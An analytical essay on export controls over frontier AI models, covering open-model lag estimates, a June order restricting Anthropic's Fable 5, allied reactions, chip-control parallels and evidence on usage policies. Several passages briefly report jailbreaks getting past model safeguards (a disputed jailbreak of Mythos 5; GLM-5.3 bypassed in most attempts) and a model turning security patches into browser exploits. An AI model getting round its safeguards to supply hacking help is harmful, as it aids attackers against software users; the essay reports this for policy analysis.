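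The delay also varies with the target. Kimi K3.1 Pro was available through Moonshot's API on 23 October (Willison, 2026, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*), 12 days before anyone could download it. A Chinese government agency might have been able to use it earlier still, since developers have working models before they announce them. A small criminal group might have needed longer than the table suggests, because it would have had to find hardware or a willing cloud provider.

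### Choosing the right estimate

A model can come close to the leaders in general ability and still be much worse at hacking. Raschka puts the earlier Kimi K3 only 95 days behind the leaders when Moonshot released its weights in July. But *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint study by UK AISI and the US Commerce Department's testing body, CAISI, found a large gap in hacking ability. In a test with 41 flaws in the software behind the Chrome browser, K3 never ran its own code on the target, the most serious outcome, while the best models did so for 20 flaws on average. In an attack on a simulated company network, K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps, compared with 28.5 for the best American models.

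*How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found open models four to six months behind on public tests but eight to ten months behind on private ones. One likely reason is that developers can prepare a model for questions they have seen. A government that relies on public scores may therefore expect a free equivalent of a restricted model too soon and drop a control that could still have delayed access to similar capabilities.

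The gap also varies. *How far behind is open-source AI?* puts it at 9.8 months for DeepSeek V3, released in December 2024, and 2.2 months for DeepSeek V4 Pro in 2026. An official who used either figure to predict the other would have been off by 7.6 months.

All of these estimates describe the past. Raschka's gap is the number of days since closed models passed the current best open model. For Kimi K3.1 Pro, it was 64 days when Moonshot released the weights, and it grew to 93 only because 29 days passed without a better open model. An official deciding on a control needs to know when open models will match today's best closed model, which nobody can measure yet.

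### What the June order delayed

A control also has to stay in force to cause the full delay. Anthropic restored Fable 5 on 1 July, so the ban itself could have delayed a user by at most about 19 days, not the full 145.

Whether the ban delayed attackers by 19 days depends on what the disputed jailbreak could do. If officials were right that it unlocked Mythos 5's full hacking ability, attackers did lose those 19 days, and the classifier that Anthropic added before restoring Fable 5 may have delayed them longer than the ban did. If Anthropic's tests were right, the delay was close to zero, because several other models could already do everything in Amazon's report.

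Attackers also gained a new alternative on 16 June, four days after the order, when Z.ai released the weights of GLM-5.2. CAISI judged its hacking ability similar to that of Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released in February. GLM-5.2 reduced what attackers lost when Fable 5 became unavailable, though it was not a substitute for Mythos 5.

### Customers and governments that looked for alternatives

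Several developers used the order to advertise. Graylin and Rosenwasser report that Z.ai marketed GLM-5.2 as a model that any company could download and run regardless of borders. Rio de Janeiro's city government published its own model, built on Alibaba's Qwen. The American defence contractor Palantir urged its customers to use open-weight models to "control their fate".

*Sakana Fugu*, a product announcement from the Japanese developer Sakana AI, promises "frontier capability without the risk of export controls". The product passes each task to a selection of other companies' models. If the best of those models are American, another export order could still make the product worse.

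Graylin and Rosenwasser think the timing of these releases was deliberate. A Sakana spokesperson called it "entirely coincidental", according to The Next Web (2026). Both could be partly right. No company could have planned and trained a leading model in the few days after the order, but a company could have changed its release date or advertising in that time. The releases are good evidence that sellers saw an opportunity, but weak evidence that customers switched.

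The order alarmed allied governments. Fortune (2026) reported that the order had confirmed European fears of an American "kill switch". According to Tom's Hardware, politicians in several countries told Euronews that access to leading models was now critical infrastructure. The British and EU governments first tried to regain access. TechRepublic's *Anthropic Fable 5 Withdrawal Exposes Sovereign AI Risks* describes their lobbying for exemptions and talks between American and EU officials about a "trusted partner" scheme. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, said more generally that it is "never a good idea to have one option".

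Much of this movement had begun earlier. At the start of June, the EU had launched a programme to reduce its dependence on foreign technology, according to Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026). The order did not cause that programme, though it may have strengthened support for it. Contracts and budgets will be more useful evidence of the order's effect, because they can show whether a ministry that had planned to buy an American service chose a model it could run itself.

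OpenRouter is a service that lets software developers send requests to many models. Graylin and Rosenwasser report that Chinese open-weight models rose from under 2% of its traffic in late 2024 to about 61% of use among the top models in 2026. They published that figure on 1 July, less than three weeks after the order, so most of the rise must have happened before the order. If the share rose steadily by 59 percentage points over 18 months, it grew by about 3.3 points a month and would have grown by about two points between the order and the article even without the order.

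Quality and price explain much of the earlier growth. DeepSeek V3 had roughly matched OpenAI's GPT-4o by December 2024 on a composite of benchmark scores by SemiAnalysis, a research firm. AISI estimated in July that one long hacking test cost about $85 with Anthropic's Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. OpenRouter's customers can switch models unusually easily, so their choices may differ from those of a bank or hospital. A researcher would need weekly figures from before and after 12 June, preferably split by the customer's country, to estimate the order's effect.

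### What the order cost defenders and laboratories

The immediate commercial damage abroad was probably small. IO+'s *Are we really going to miss Mythos and Fable?* (2026) notes that the models were only days old, so few European companies could have built a business around them. A similar order against a model that hospitals and factories had used for a year would do far more damage.

Defenders had more to lose in a short time. Members of Project Glasswing found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in about five months, or roughly 65 a day. If the order had stopped all this work for the 14 days when no customer could use Mythos 5, about 900 findings would have come two weeks late. The actual number was probably lower, because some members may still have been able to use the earlier Mythos Preview, which the order did not name. Foreign members had to wait longer than American ones, even when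 both were protecting the same widely used software.

A foreign developer can gain from such a gap. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai offered to use a GLM model to scan open-source projects for flaws. Volunteers who maintain those projects may reasonably accept, especially if they can't get an American model of the same quality.

The order harmed American laboratories mainly by disrupting the work of their foreign staff. Graylin and Rosenwasser put the foreign-born share of technical staff at leading laboratories at up to 70%. The order covered fewer people than that, because many foreign-born engineers are US citizens or permanent residents. Suppose a laboratory has 1,000 technical staff, of whom 700 were born abroad, and 350 of those count as foreign persons. If each of the 350 did a fifth less work over the ten working days before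 the exemption of 26 June, the laboratory would lose 700 days of one person's work.

The longer-term harm could be greater if engineers decide to work in another country, but no one appears to have measured whether any did. A permanent rule of this kind would affect recruitment much more than a two-week interruption.

Americans' loss of access is harder to classify. AI Frontiers' *What Export Controls on Anthropic’s Most Advanced Models Mean for Europe* considers it plausible that the government wanted to block Fable 5 for everyone and used an export control because it was the available tool. If so, the domestic shutdown was part of what the order achieved. If the government wanted only to keep foreign spies out, the shutdown was a large, unintended harm. This is one reason to require officials to state their purpose beforehand.

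### What chip controls suggest

No control on a deployed model has lasted long enough to study. The nearest case is the United States' restrictions on China's access to advanced AI chips, which have been in place since 2022.

Export controls on advanced chips may have slowed Chinese laboratories. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that the company's main problem was the ban on these chips, not money. Smuggling also suggests that the chips Chinese buyers could get legally were inadequate or scarce, since buyers would otherwise have had little reason to take the risk. In 2025, researchers at the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, estimated that smugglers had brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with 140,000 as the central figure. Just Security's *Amid the Open-Source AI Debate, America Needs a New Theory* accepts that controls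 still impose costs and delays, particularly on equipment for making chips, but argues that they can no longer decide which country leads in AI.

The opposite reading is that the controls made China self-sufficient sooner. Graylin and Rosenwasser argue that the controls pushed Chinese companies to build cheaper models and domestic hardware, which narrowed the gap. The open-weight figures fit that view, since the best open models are now mostly Chinese and closer to the leaders than they were in late 2024. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, is 177 days behind on Raschka's index, about twice as far as Kimi K3.1 Pro. But Ergo is a poor measure of what unrestricted access to chips allows, because most leading American developers keep their best models closed.

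A narrower gap does not show that the controls failed, because Chinese laboratories might have closed it completely without them. Distillation and smuggled chips may also have helped the laboratories catch up, in which case better enforcement might have kept the gap wider.

Washington began to license sales of Nvidia's H200 chip to China in 2026, but those sales made up less than 1% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue in the second quarter, according to Roll Call's *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet* (2026). The low sales could mean that Chinese companies no longer needed American chips. But Graylin and Rosenwasser report that Beijing discouraged its laboratories from buying the H200, even though it was better than the Chinese chips available to them, which suggests that the laboratories still wanted it. The best explanation may be that the controls hurt the laboratories while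 leading their government to accept that harm for the sake of a domestic chip industry.

The cost to American companies is easier to measure. Economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York and elsewhere estimated in 2024 that export controls aimed at China had reduced the market value of the affected American suppliers by about $130 billion. The figure covers more than AI chips and measures investors' expectations rather than lost sales.

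Controls on models could probably achieve no more than controls on chips, which are easier to restrict. A Chinese laboratory needs tens of thousands of chips, few factories can make them, and each chip can be in only one place. But a single stolen or published copy of a model's weights can supply everyone.

### Evidence on conduct rules and usage policies

No published study appears to have measured whether a conduct rule reduced the harm from AI models. California's and the EU's rules have been enforceable for less than a year, and New York's law has not yet taken effect. California's SB 53 was in force during the July intrusion into Hugging Face and did not prevent it, but we can't tell from one failure how many other incidents the law prevented.

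To judge whether a rule works, independent testers could look for the same weaknesses at developers above and below its legal threshold, before and after it takes effect. This would be better than comparing the number of incidents before and after, because a new duty to report incidents can raise the count even if no more of them occur.

There is more evidence on usage policies, though most of it comes from the developers. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), a study for Anthropic, found that simple jailbreaks got past the safeguards of Z.ai's GLM-5.3 in 64% to 100% of attempts, but never succeeded against Claude models with their safeguards on. This is good evidence that a developer can make its own hosted model harder to misuse, but much weaker evidence that total harm falls, because an attacker whom Claude refuses can use GLM-5.3.

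Project Glasswing is the closest thing to evidence that restricting access gave defenders useful time. Fasano and colleagues credit it with giving them a head start of about five months before the release of GLM-5.3, an open-weight model with similar abilities. But they did not estimate how many of the 10,000 vulnerabilities the defenders would have found anyway, or how many they repaired in time.

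A software flaw can remain dangerous after developers fix it, until users install the fix. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* describes a test in which researchers gave GLM-5.3 security fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet sent to users. The model turned them into working attacks on six releases of the browser, at about $1,000 each. A government that restricts a model to give defenders time should therefore count the flaws that users have patched, because the number discovered overstates the benefit.

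Action against distillation may also have had an effect, but the evidence is too weak to show that it slowed Chinese laboratories. 佘 (2026), in *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？*, a Chinese technology commentary, describes more than two months of mostly minor Chinese releases after American developers strengthened their defences against copying. Some observers took this as proof that Chinese laboratories had depended on copying. 佘 disagrees, citing the large advance Kimi K3.1 Pro made in October despite those defences. Laboratories also often go two months between major models, and the quiet period was incomplete, since Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 in the middle of August.
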